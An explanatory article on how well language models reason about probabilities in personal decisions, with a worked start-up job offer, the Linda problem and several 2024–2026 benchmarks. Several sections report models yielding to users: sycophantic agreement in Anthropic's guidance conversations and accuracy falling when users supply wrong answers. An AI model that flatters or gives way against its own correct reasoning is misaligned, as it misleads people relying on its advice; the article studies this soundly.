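# How reliably language models reason through personal decisions framed in probabilities

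## The calculations behind a personal decision

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from a very large body of text to reply to what people type. People ask them factual questions and also seek advice on decisions, such as whether to accept a job, see a doctor about a symptom, or put savings into shares. The outcomes of such choices are uncertain, so good advice depends partly on handling probabilities correctly. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to measure how well the models do this.

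### Who asks, and how often

In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24% used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). One in five had used one to get medical advice. The best figures are for health. In June, 34% of adults gave at least one health reason for using a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026): 25% wanted to find the cause of symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Worldwide, one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, according to *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026)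 from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, though that count includes questions about insurance claims and bills as well as medical choices.

Surveys disagree about how many people use AI for financial guidance. Gallup polled 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over between 20 March and 6 April 2026, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026). Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Gallup's own account of the poll, that three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance in the past year and 18% of those people had used AI tools for it. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys from 2025 that put the share far higher, at over half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. The US figure is hard to believe, because Pew put the share of people who use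 a chatbot for any purpose at 49% in early 2026.

The figures for career advice are similarly doubtful. Harris Poll and Ruth AI (2026) found in July that 45% of US adults had used AI for career or work-related advice, and one in three for advice on pay. If 49% of adults use chatbots, as Pew found, that would mean about nine in ten chatbot users had asked about their careers. Ruth AI sells career advice, which is another reason to treat the 45% as an upper limit.

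Most of these polls count looking something up together with asking what to do. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counted only the second in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). From a random sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, its researchers kept about 639,000 from distinct users and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do, typically in the form "Should I…?". About 6% qualified, some 38,000 conversations. Health made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some involved high stakes, such as medication doses, credit card debt or immigration, and some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. The study covers only Claude, which 6% of US adults use, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, according to Pew's February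 survey, so the mix of topics may differ for other chatbots. The study's figure of 6% of conversations is still the best available estimate of how often people ask a chatbot for help with a personal decision.

### Six terms

A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that measures how likely something is. For a one-off event, it helps to think of many similar cases. A 9% chance means the event happens in about 9 of every 100.

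A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another is true, written P(A | B). Gallup's 18% is the chance that an American used AI for financial guidance, given that the person sought guidance at all. Since 75% of adults sought guidance, the share of all adults who used AI for it is 75% × 18%, or about 13.5%. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) left out the condition and gave the figure as "About 20% of Americans", which is nearly 50% too high. Journalists and poll readers often make this mistake, and it can seriously distort a decision.

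A *base rate* is how common something is in the relevant group, before considering any evidence about the individual case. The group is the *reference class*, and choosing it takes judgement. Someone guessing whether a particular guidance-seeker had used AI could start from Gallup's 18%. If they learned that the person was a baby boomer, they would do better to start from 7%, the rate Kemp reports for that generation.

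The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a 10% chance of paying 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5. *Utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is to the person deciding, and it need not be proportional to money.

A *decision threshold* is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. The harm from each of the two possible mistakes determines this threshold. If a doctor puts a patient's chance of an infection at 20%, treatment is justified when the drug is harmless and the infection dangerous, but waiting is better when the drug is harsh and the infection mild. The same belief can therefore justify different actions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this principle from statistical decision theory and base their tests on it in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic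 Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

### A job offer, worked through

Suppose a person's present job will pay 360,000 over the next four years. A start-up offers 300,000 over the same period plus stock options, which are rights to buy its shares later at a price fixed now. The options will be worth 900,000 if three things happen, and nothing otherwise:

- another company buys the start-up (a 30% chance);
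- the sale is large enough for the options to pay (50%, given a sale);
- the person still works there at the time (60%, given a sale of that size).

All the figures are hypothetical, and to keep the sums short, assume that salary comes to 300,000 even if the person leaves early.

If 1,000 people accepted this same offer, about 300 would see the firm sold. The price would be high enough for 150 of them, and 90 of those 150 would still work there to collect the payout. The chance of the payout is therefore 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.09, or 9%. Multiplying is correct because each chance is conditional on the step before it.

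The expected value of moving is the salary plus 9% of the options' value, or 300,000 + 0.09 × 900,000 = 381,000. This is 21,000 more than the expected value of staying.

The same comparison also gives a break-even chance. Moving means giving up a certain 60,000 in salary for a chance at 900,000, so it gains money on average if the chance of the payout exceeds 60,000 ÷ 900,000, about 6.7%. The chance here is 9%, so someone who cares only about the average would move.

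| Outcome | Chance | Four-year total | Compared with staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | certain | 360,000 | 0 |
| Move, options pay | 9% | 1,200,000 | 840,000 ahead |
| Move, options worthless | 91% | 300,000 | 60,000 behind |

So moving has the higher average payoff, but a person who moves will almost certainly end up poorer for it. An adviser who gives only one of these facts misleads the user.

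The margin is also thin. If the other two chances hold, moving has the lower expected value once the chance of a sale falls below about 22%. Confusing two kinds of chance can also reverse the recommendation. The 60% is the chance of still being there *given* a large sale, and employees who can see a rich sale coming have good reason to stay for it. The chance of lasting the four years whatever happens to the firm might be only 40%. Using 40% by mistake lowers the payout chance to 6% and the expected value of moving to 354,000, below that of not moving.

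### Why the higher average does not settle it

The mover receives either 300,000 or 1,200,000, and can't repeat the choice enough times to average 381,000. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on what those two sums would mean to the person.

For most people the first 100,000 matters more than the tenth. A common model treats every doubling of income as equally valuable (mathematically, utility is the logarithm of income). Going from 300,000 to 1,200,000 is two doublings, so a 9% chance of it is worth 0.18 of a doubling on average. Staying, which lifts 300,000 to 360,000 for certain, is worth 0.26 of a doubling. On this measure the person should stay, because the start-up's offer is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 340,000. Moving would become the better choice if the chance of the payout were above about 13%, roughly twice the break-even chance for money alone.

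If the same person has savings of a million, and the same rule is applied to savings and income together, losing 60,000 barely matters and moving comes out very slightly ahead. The odds and the attitude to money are the same in both cases. Only the savings differ, and the user may never have mentioned them.

The decision also depends on more than money. Somebody who would happily give up 60,000 for more interesting work needs no payout, so the threshold falls to zero. But the example also assumes that the only loss from a failed start-up is the lower salary. The simulated people in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues face harsher and probably more realistic conditions. They are averse to risk, they can lose their jobs, and unemployment lowers their pay for a long time after they find work again. Adding these factors to the job offer raises the threshold.

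Expected value is still useful. It shows that the offer is close, which is worth knowing when the headline number is 900,000, and it gives a figure that a person can adjust for savings, tolerance for risk and ambition. An adviser who goes straight to "follow your passion" or "play it safe" loses this information. But the calculation can't supply the user's own utility, so the adviser has to ask about that or state what it is assuming.

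### What an adviser has to get right

The person with the offer will ask something like "Should I leave my job for a start-up that's giving me 900k in options?" and is unlikely to list three conditional probabilities. The adviser must recognise that the question calls for comparing a certain loss with an uncertain gain, even though it doesn't mention probability. An adviser could easily make general remarks about start-up culture, or judge whether 900,000 is a generous grant, without ever calculating the number that the decision depends on.

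Next, the adviser has to combine the chances. Averaging 30%, 50% and 60% instead of multiplying them gives 47%, which puts the job's expected value at 720,000 when it is 381,000. Using the 30% alone gives 570,000. An adviser can make these errors even when every input is correct. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) distinguishes inaccurate probabilities, such as a 10% chance of rain in London in December, from probabilities that are inconsistent with each other, such as a higher chance of rain and snow than of rain. (Many people make the second error in the Linda problem, rating "feminist and bank teller" above "bank teller".) An adviser could multiply correctly and still be wrong because the 30% was a guess.

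The 30% estimate should start from a base rate, the share of comparable start-ups that find a buyer within four years, and then change with the evidence. If the founder mentions that a large company is interested, the estimate should rise. The size of the increase depends on how often founders say such things when no sale follows, and it can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Because the recommendation depends on whether the chance of a sale is above or below 22%, a modest error in this step is enough to reverse it.

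Once it has a probability, the adviser still has to weigh the options by comparing 9% with a threshold that suits this user. Sun and colleagues ask models for a probability and a choice in separate prompts to distinguish a wrong belief from a sound belief followed by a poor choice. In the job example, a model might work out 9% correctly and then recommend staying "because the payout is unlikely". That advice is right for a cautious user with no savings, though the reason is incomplete, and it is probably wrong for a rich user.

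The recommendation should also stay the same when the user changes the wording. "A 91% chance of ending up 60,000 behind" and "a 9% chance of ending up 840,000 ahead" describe the same job. If a model advises against the first and in favour of the second, users who phrase the question hopefully get different advice from those who phrase it anxiously. Pressure from the user can also distort the advice, for example when someone badly wants the start-up job and argues for it. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 18% of the guidance conversations in which people pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which they did not. The conversations date from spring 2026, so the Claude models involved are older than Claude Fable 5.2.

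Finally, the adviser has to give the user a roughly accurate picture of the result. "There's a real chance this pays off" is true at 9%, but a reader could easily take it to mean one in three. In two or three sentences, the adviser can explain that about 9 people in 100 would collect, that the other 91 would finish 60,000 worse off than if they had stayed, and that the answer depends heavily on the guess about a sale. The user can then correct that guess if, for example, they have worked in the industry and know that firms like this one hardly ever find a buyer.

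## Recognising which calculation a question calls for

If an adviser doesn't recognise that the job offer question calls for multiplying three chances, it will get the wrong answer, however good its arithmetic is.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told seven language models that a user needed a car cleaned and that the car wash was 100 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Six of the seven favoured walking in all six wordings, although the car has to be at the car wash. Every model moved towards driving when the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, so the number seems to have triggered the mistake. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek made the same error at 50 metres. The paper calls this *salience bias*, meaning that a prominent number outweighs an unstated requirement. The 900,000 in the job offer could have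 a similar effect.

Skill at advanced mathematics doesn't rule this failure out. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, cite that result and report that models commercially available at about the same time often fail on probability problems that need only elementary methods.

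### Textbook exercises and trick questions

Avena and colleagues at the University of Florence assembled 70 problems in discrete probability, which deals with countable outcomes such as dice rolls and draws from a bag. Fifty are standard exercises from an Italian university textbook. The other 20 are counterintuitive, so the usual mental shortcuts lead to a wrong answer. The team tested two configurations from each of eight companies, one with a *reasoning mode*, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, and one without. Each configuration tried every problem four times. The models, which included ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, are all older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The study did not include a Claude model.

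Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook exercises, where nine of the 16 configurations scored above 99%, and 59% on the counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning mode on had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, at 84%. Reasoning mode made little difference to the textbook scores, which had little room to rise, and considerably more to the counterintuitive ones. Mistral Large 3 was the one notable exception.

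*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), by the same three authors, contains all 20 problems with solutions. One of them could come from a real conversation. Buses pass a stop at random intervals, every ten minutes on average, but each day there is a 1% chance of a strike. At 10 in the morning, someone has waited an hour without seeing a bus. How much longer should they expect to wait?

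If the buses are running, the expected wait is still ten minutes, because with random arrivals the time already spent waiting makes no difference. But on a normal day an hour without a bus has a probability of about 0.25%, which is smaller than the 1% chance of a strike, so after an hour a strike is about 80% likely. If there is a strike, the next bus comes after midnight, about 865 minutes away on average. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected wait of 696 minutes. Each step is easy for a student who thinks to ask whether the buses are running.

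Some answers in the key are open to dispute. In another problem, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and a witness sees that one of the two is a petunia. The key gives the chance that both are petunias as one half, which assumes that the witness saw only one plant. The wording also allows that the witness knows only that at least one is a petunia, in which case the chance is one third. With 20 problems, each counts for five percentage points of accuracy, so the 0.59 is a rough figure. But the gap between the two sets equals more than seven problems, and a few ambiguous questions can't explain it.

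### A puzzle whose famous answer is wrong

In the Monty Hall problem a contestant picks one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is right only one time in three and the host can always find a goat to show.

Avena and colleagues changed the prize. Behind the doors are a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which a billionaire has lost and will pay a great deal to recover. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the others at random from those that hide a sheep, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary one. Imagine 600 contestants:

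- 200 pick the billionaire's sheep. The host has to show the ordinary one, so all 200 see it.
- 200 pick the car. The host chooses between two sheep at random, and about 100 see the ordinary one.
- 200 pick the ordinary sheep. The host has to show the billionaire's, so none of them is in the position the puzzle describes.

That leaves 300 contestants who see the ordinary sheep, and 200 of them have already picked the right door, so staying wins two times in three. Several models nevertheless answered "switch", which is correct for the original problem.

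The team also disguised other classic paradoxes by keeping the structure and changing the story. Most models were almost perfect on the originals, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group can reverse when the groups are merged. On the disguised versions, scores fell by over 20% on average, and the configurations without reasoning mode did worst.

That figure could be off in either direction. Some of the stronger models recognised the source despite the disguise, so the test may understate how much they rely on memory. But the sheep puzzle is harder than the original, because the contestant learns something from which sheep appears. Part of the drop may come from this added difficulty.

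### When the easy version is the harder one

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) named this kind of failure in *A Peek into Token Bias*. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read. A model shows *token bias* if its answers shift in a predictable direction when the wording changes but the logic doesn't. One test used a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses in as few races as possible. GPT-4 and Claude solved it less often when the horses became other animals, such as bunnies. Replacing the name Linda, from the bank-teller problem, with Bob in a worked example lowered the scores of every model tested. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the drop that Avena and colleagues measured suggests that later models still have the problem.

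Testing models on easier versions of puzzles rules out added difficulty as the reason they fail. Malek, Ge and colleagues (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, 2025) made "unpuzzles" by editing a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving it takes some ingenuity. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

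Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% of the puzzles and 63% of the unpuzzles, and GPT-4o fell from 75% to 20%. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest fall, from 88% to 74%. For 64 of the unpuzzles the researchers also wrote a version with the same easy logic in a new story, with football fans in place of chameleons. These are the scores on that subset:

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new story |
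|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All the models did better once the story no longer resembled the famous one, so they could do the easy reasoning but the resemblance misled them. Models with a reasoning mode generally did better on the easy versions than those without, and the resemblance hardly affected o3 on this subset. The newest models tested are from 2025, so the error may well be rarer now.

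The problem persisted in mid-2026, at least with reasoning mode off. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 30 riddles and 30 look-alikes with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the look-alike, he simply leaves on Monday. The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9% of the riddles and 50.7% of the look-alikes right, while 100 adults got 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail on the look-alike, which strongly suggests that the models were answering from memory.

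A model can even abandon a correct calculation for a memorised answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote existing mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes gave the original answer. One model calculated the correct answer, −1, but kept reasoning and changed it to 20, the answer to the original problem. Models gave the original answer less often when the problem was recent and so less likely to have been in their training data.

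The person most at risk of bad advice is someone whose situation looks like a textbook case but differs in one important detail, because the model may respond to the textbook case instead.

### When the user offers an answer

People who ask for advice often have a view already. Avena and colleagues tested how this affects models by adding a wrong answer to each counterintuitive problem, worded as the user's own opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% when they gave only an answer that matched a typical human mistake, and by 7% when they added a faulty argument of the sort people make. It fell by 34% when they used a wrong answer and argument that one of the models had produced earlier. These falls are relative, so accuracy that starts at 0.59 stays above 0.5 in the first two conditions and drops to about 0.4 in the third. Every configuration lost accuracy, though Gemini 3 Flash held up best.

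Avena and colleagues suggest that arguments written by models persuade other models because they look so much like correct ones. The third set of hints may also have pointed to mistakes that models were already inclined to make, whereas the human mistakes are widely covered in textbooks. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A user who adds "I'd guess it's about fifty-fifty" is therefore taking a modest risk. Pasting in one chatbot's reasoning and asking another for a second opinion is much riskier, though it is a natural thing to do before an important decision. It is safer to ask the second model the original question without showing it the first answer. The user should still include facts, such as that three similar start-ups failed to find a buyer, but can hold back conclusions like "so it's probably hopeless" until the model has answered.

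The bare answer did slightly more harm than the answer with a human argument attached. That could be chance, since there were only 20 problems, but *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about images. Of five kinds of pressure from the user, a flat assertion drew the most agreement and was the hardest to undo. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that wrong beliefs stated by the user also lowered the accuracy of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao on factual questions taken from real search queries, though DeepSeek's fell much less than the other two models'.

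Reasoning mode is an unreliable defence here. Avena and colleagues found no clear benefit from it against hints, and in the study of search questions its effect varied by model. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning reduced agreement with the user, especially when the model's own first answer was correct, but that it could also make the remaining cases of agreement harder to spot.

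Reasoning mode doesn't seem to help much with judgement calls either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions in two versions each, one of which contained an irrelevant nudge such as a stray number. The nudges shifted the answers of reasoning models very slightly more than those of matched models without reasoning, but the difference (0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) was within the range of chance. The models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, predate the current generation, and they did not reason for long. GPT-5.1 averaged under 120 tokens per answer however large a budget Kraishan allowed. The study therefore provides little evidence about long deliberation, but it is a reason to doubt that the gains on puzzles carry over to decisions with no calculation to check.

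### Everyday sums

Most users don't ask chatbots to solve puzzles, so tests with ordinary calculations matter too. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues gave five chatbots 500 everyday problems in October 2025, on subjects such as savings, body weight and lottery odds. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Scores ranged from 42% to 77% in finance and from 45% to 55% in health and sport.

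Those scores understate how well the chatbots did. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it matched the reference to the last displayed digit, so a body mass index of 31.8 failed where the reference was 31.9. Rounding and precision accounted for 35% of all errors, and counting those answers as correct would raise the average score from about 54% to about 70%. Most of the team work for Omni Calculator, which runs a website of calculators and has an interest in the result. Some reference answers also come from rules of thumb, such as the formula for a puppy's adult weight.

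Slips in arithmetic made up 33% of errors, as when ChatGPT-5 chose a suitable method for a lottery question and then miscounted the possible draws. A wrong formula accounted for 13% of errors, a wrong assumption for 12%, and a misread input for 5%. These last three are mistakes in setting up the problem, and together they affected roughly one answer in seven. A chatbot can avoid most arithmetic slips by using a calculator, but the calculator won't correct a wrong formula.

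All five chatbots are more than a year old, and Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 may do much better. But the ORCA questions give the numbers and name the quantity wanted, such as the balance on a deposit after 18 months, so the right calculation is easier to recognise than in most requests for advice. Someone asking whether to pay off a loan or invest the money gives neither the numbers nor the quantity to calculate.

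## Combining the chances of several events

After identifying the uncertain events a decision depends on, an adviser has to combine their chances. *Compounding* means using the separate chances to work out how likely it is that all the events happen, or that at least one does. The arithmetic is short, but people's intuitions about it are poor, and some language models give a chance for the combined outcome that is inconsistent with the chances they give for the separate events.

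### Three rules

To find the chance that all of several events happen, multiply, taking each chance on the condition that the earlier events have happened. For two events:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The payout in the job offer came from this rule. If the events are *independent*, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the other, P(B | A) equals P(B). If a plan needs five independent steps to go well, and each has a 90% chance, the plan has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of success.

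The chance that at least one event happens is 1 minus the chance that none does. Suppose a house has a 2% chance of flooding each year and the buyer plans to stay for 20 years. The chance of no flood is 0.98²⁰, about 67%, so the chance of at least one is 33%. Adding 2% twenty times gives 40%, which is too high because it counts a house that floods in two different years twice. Quoting only the 2% would mislead a buyer more. Similarly, a job-seeker with a 5% chance at each of 30 applications has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one offer.

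The *law of total probability* covers an event that can come about under different conditions. If the conditions z don't overlap and cover every case, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where Σ means adding up over all the conditions. In words, the overall chance is the average of the chances under each condition, weighted by how likely each condition is.

### What goes wrong when events are not independent

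The 79% figure depends on every application having a 5% chance, whatever happened to the others. Suppose instead that 5% is an average, and that half the applicants have a 9% chance each time while the other half have 1%. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 470 of the 500 strong ones (94%) and 130 of the 500 weak ones (26%) get at least one offer. That is about 600 applicants in total, so the overall chance is 60%.

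The average number of offers is 1.5 per applicant in both versions. In the mixed group, though, strong applicants average 2.7 offers and weak ones 0.3, so more people end up with none. After ten rejections, an applicant from this group has about a 70% chance of being weak, which lowers the chance of an offer from the next application from 5% to about 3.4%. A chatbot that tells this person to keep going because "30 applications give you a 79% chance" does the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumes that every application has a 5% chance.

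When every step of a plan must succeed, dependence between the steps can raise the chance that they all do. For example, a renovation might have five steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If one competent builder does all five, the steps will tend to go well or badly together, and the chance that all succeed could be as high as 90%. If no two steps ever fail in the same project, the chance is only 50%. Multiplying the five chances gives 59%, which is correct only if the steps are independent. An adviser who gives that figure should state this assumption or ask the user what would make each step fail.

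### The Linda problem

The best-known error in this area is the *conjunction error*, which is rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda as 31, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most (85%) chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

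Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge by resemblance. Linda's description fits a feminist but not a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match even though it narrows the possibilities. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

A plausible cause can lead people into the same error as a good resemblance. Of 115 students, 58% thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The error rate dropped to 29% when the age belonged to an unrelated man, which breaks the causal link.

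This matters for plans because a plan is a story in which one event causes the next. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of attendees, mostly professional analysts, for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The owner of the start-up options could easily make a similar mistake. "A large company wants the technology, so it buys the firm at a good price" sounds more likely than "someone buys the firm", but it is less likely. Tversky and Kahneman added that people tend to overrate careful plans because it is easy to imagine succeeding through a series of likely steps, whereas failure can happen in many ways that are each improbable.

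Expertise gave limited protection against this error. In 91% of cases, practising physicians ranked a common symptom and a rare one occurring together as more likely than the rare one alone. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the same error on the Linda problem.

### Did people misread the question?

Some psychologists think much of this is a misunderstanding. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that in everyday speech "probable" can also mean plausible or credible. A listener who assumes the experimenter described Linda for a reason will look for a meaning of the word that makes the description relevant, and mathematical probability makes it irrelevant.

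Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the conjunction error. The students then had to explain "probability", as used in the problem, to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had made the error gave no mathematical paraphrase. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that people make far fewer errors when asked how many women in a group like Linda are bank tellers because "how many" has only a mathematical meaning.

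Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated part of the objection. People might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist, so they reworded it as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still made the error. When they asked which statement people would rather bet $10 on, 56% made it. They also ran a game that used neither "and" nor "probable". Students chose a sequence of colours that would win them $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which can never be the better bet because whenever it comes up, the shorter one does too. Among those playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

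Misreading probably explains a good part of the 85%, since the figure fell so far under the clearer wordings, but it can't explain the dice result. Language models learn from ordinary writing, where "likely" has the same double meaning, and their users ask "how likely is it that…?" just as loosely. A test of models should therefore ask for numbers rather than the "more probable" option.

### From conjunction quizzes to checks on numbers

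The early tests mostly asked models to choose between options. Jiang and colleagues, whose 2024 study introduced the term "token bias", generated new conjunction problems from a collection of everyday stories so that models could not have memorised them. In one, Michelle is hungry and finds her fridge empty, and the options are that she buys food at the grocery store, or that she does so "because" of a reason supplied by a model. They concluded that most models of the time struggled with this kind of reasoning. But the word "because" can lead readers to judge the quality of the explanation, which is the same objection that Hertwig and Gigerenzer raised.

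In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked language models for the probability of one event at a time and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. For example, the chance of rain, plus the chance of cold without rain, minus the chance of rain or cold, must equal zero. The models' answers deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's do. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully consistent.

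The pattern suggests that each answer is pulled towards 50%. Zhu and Griffiths describe this with a theory of human judgement in which a person imagines a few cases, counts how often the event happens, and blends the result with a prior expectation. A simple version with illustrative numbers is

reported chance = 0.8 × underlying chance + 0.1

so that 5% becomes 14%, 50% stays put, and 90% becomes 82%. The check on rain and cold then misses by 0.1, because it adds two chances and subtracts only one, and each comes with an extra 0.1. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but compounding makes the distortion much larger. For a plan with five independent steps at a true 90% each, such a model would report 82% for every step and 57% for the whole plan, but the five reported steps multiply to 37%. A user would get a very different answer depending on whether they asked about the plan or about its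 parts.

By 2026 the textbook conjunction error was rare in direct tests. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on 50 conjunction problems, and the models made the error on 0% to 10% of them.

The same study found that a simpler inconsistency was common. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the chance that something succeeds and, separately, for the chance that it fails, in 60 scenarios such as a student taking an exam. The two chances should add up to 100%, but the average total was about 110% for GPT-5.4, 104% for Gemini Pro 3.1 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the scenario stated the rate, every model reported it. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but overstating the chance of failure would raise the total just as much, so it is better evidence of inconsistency than of optimism.

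Suppose a model gives someone a 30% chance of passing a driving test, but an 80% chance of failing when asked about failing instead. Over three independent attempts, the first answer implies a 66% chance of passing at least once, and the second implies 49%.

### Asking for the whole and the parts

The most thorough test of this kind on recent models comes from October 2026. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether seven models obey the law of total probability when they have to infer one of the conditions from evidence. One item concerns a textile plant that may close. Three news sources have reported on it, and each source is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The prompt gives each source's track record. Potash asked, in separate conversations, for

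- the chance that the plant closes;
- the chance that one particular source is careful, and the chance that it is careless;
- the chance that the plant closes if that source is careful, and if it is careless.

The correct answers are 30.7% for the closure, 25.8% and 74.2% for the source, and 11.4% and 37.4% for the closure under each condition. These are consistent, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, but a model's own answers may not be. Potash compared each direct answer with the figure calculated from the model's answers for the parts and called the difference the *residual*.

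The study measures the residual in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). On this scale, mistaking a 1% chance for 2% counts about as much as mistaking a 33% chance for 50%. The seven models' average residuals range from 0.08 to 0.37, or about two to nine percentage points for chances close to 50%.

A model can also contradict itself just because its answers vary with the wording. Potash therefore put some of the items in three wordings. If a model's direct answer is above the rebuilt one by ten points, then below it by eight, then below it by two, the model is unstable, and averaging several answers would help. If the gap is about ten points every time, the judgements themselves conflict, and asking again won't fix them. The study calls this second kind *persistent*. The results, all in log-odds:

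| Model | Average residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Lean of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | +0.14 |

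The persistent part can exceed the average residual because Potash calculated it only on the reworded items, with a method that gives large gaps extra weight. DeepSeek, for instance, was almost exact on most items and far off on a few.

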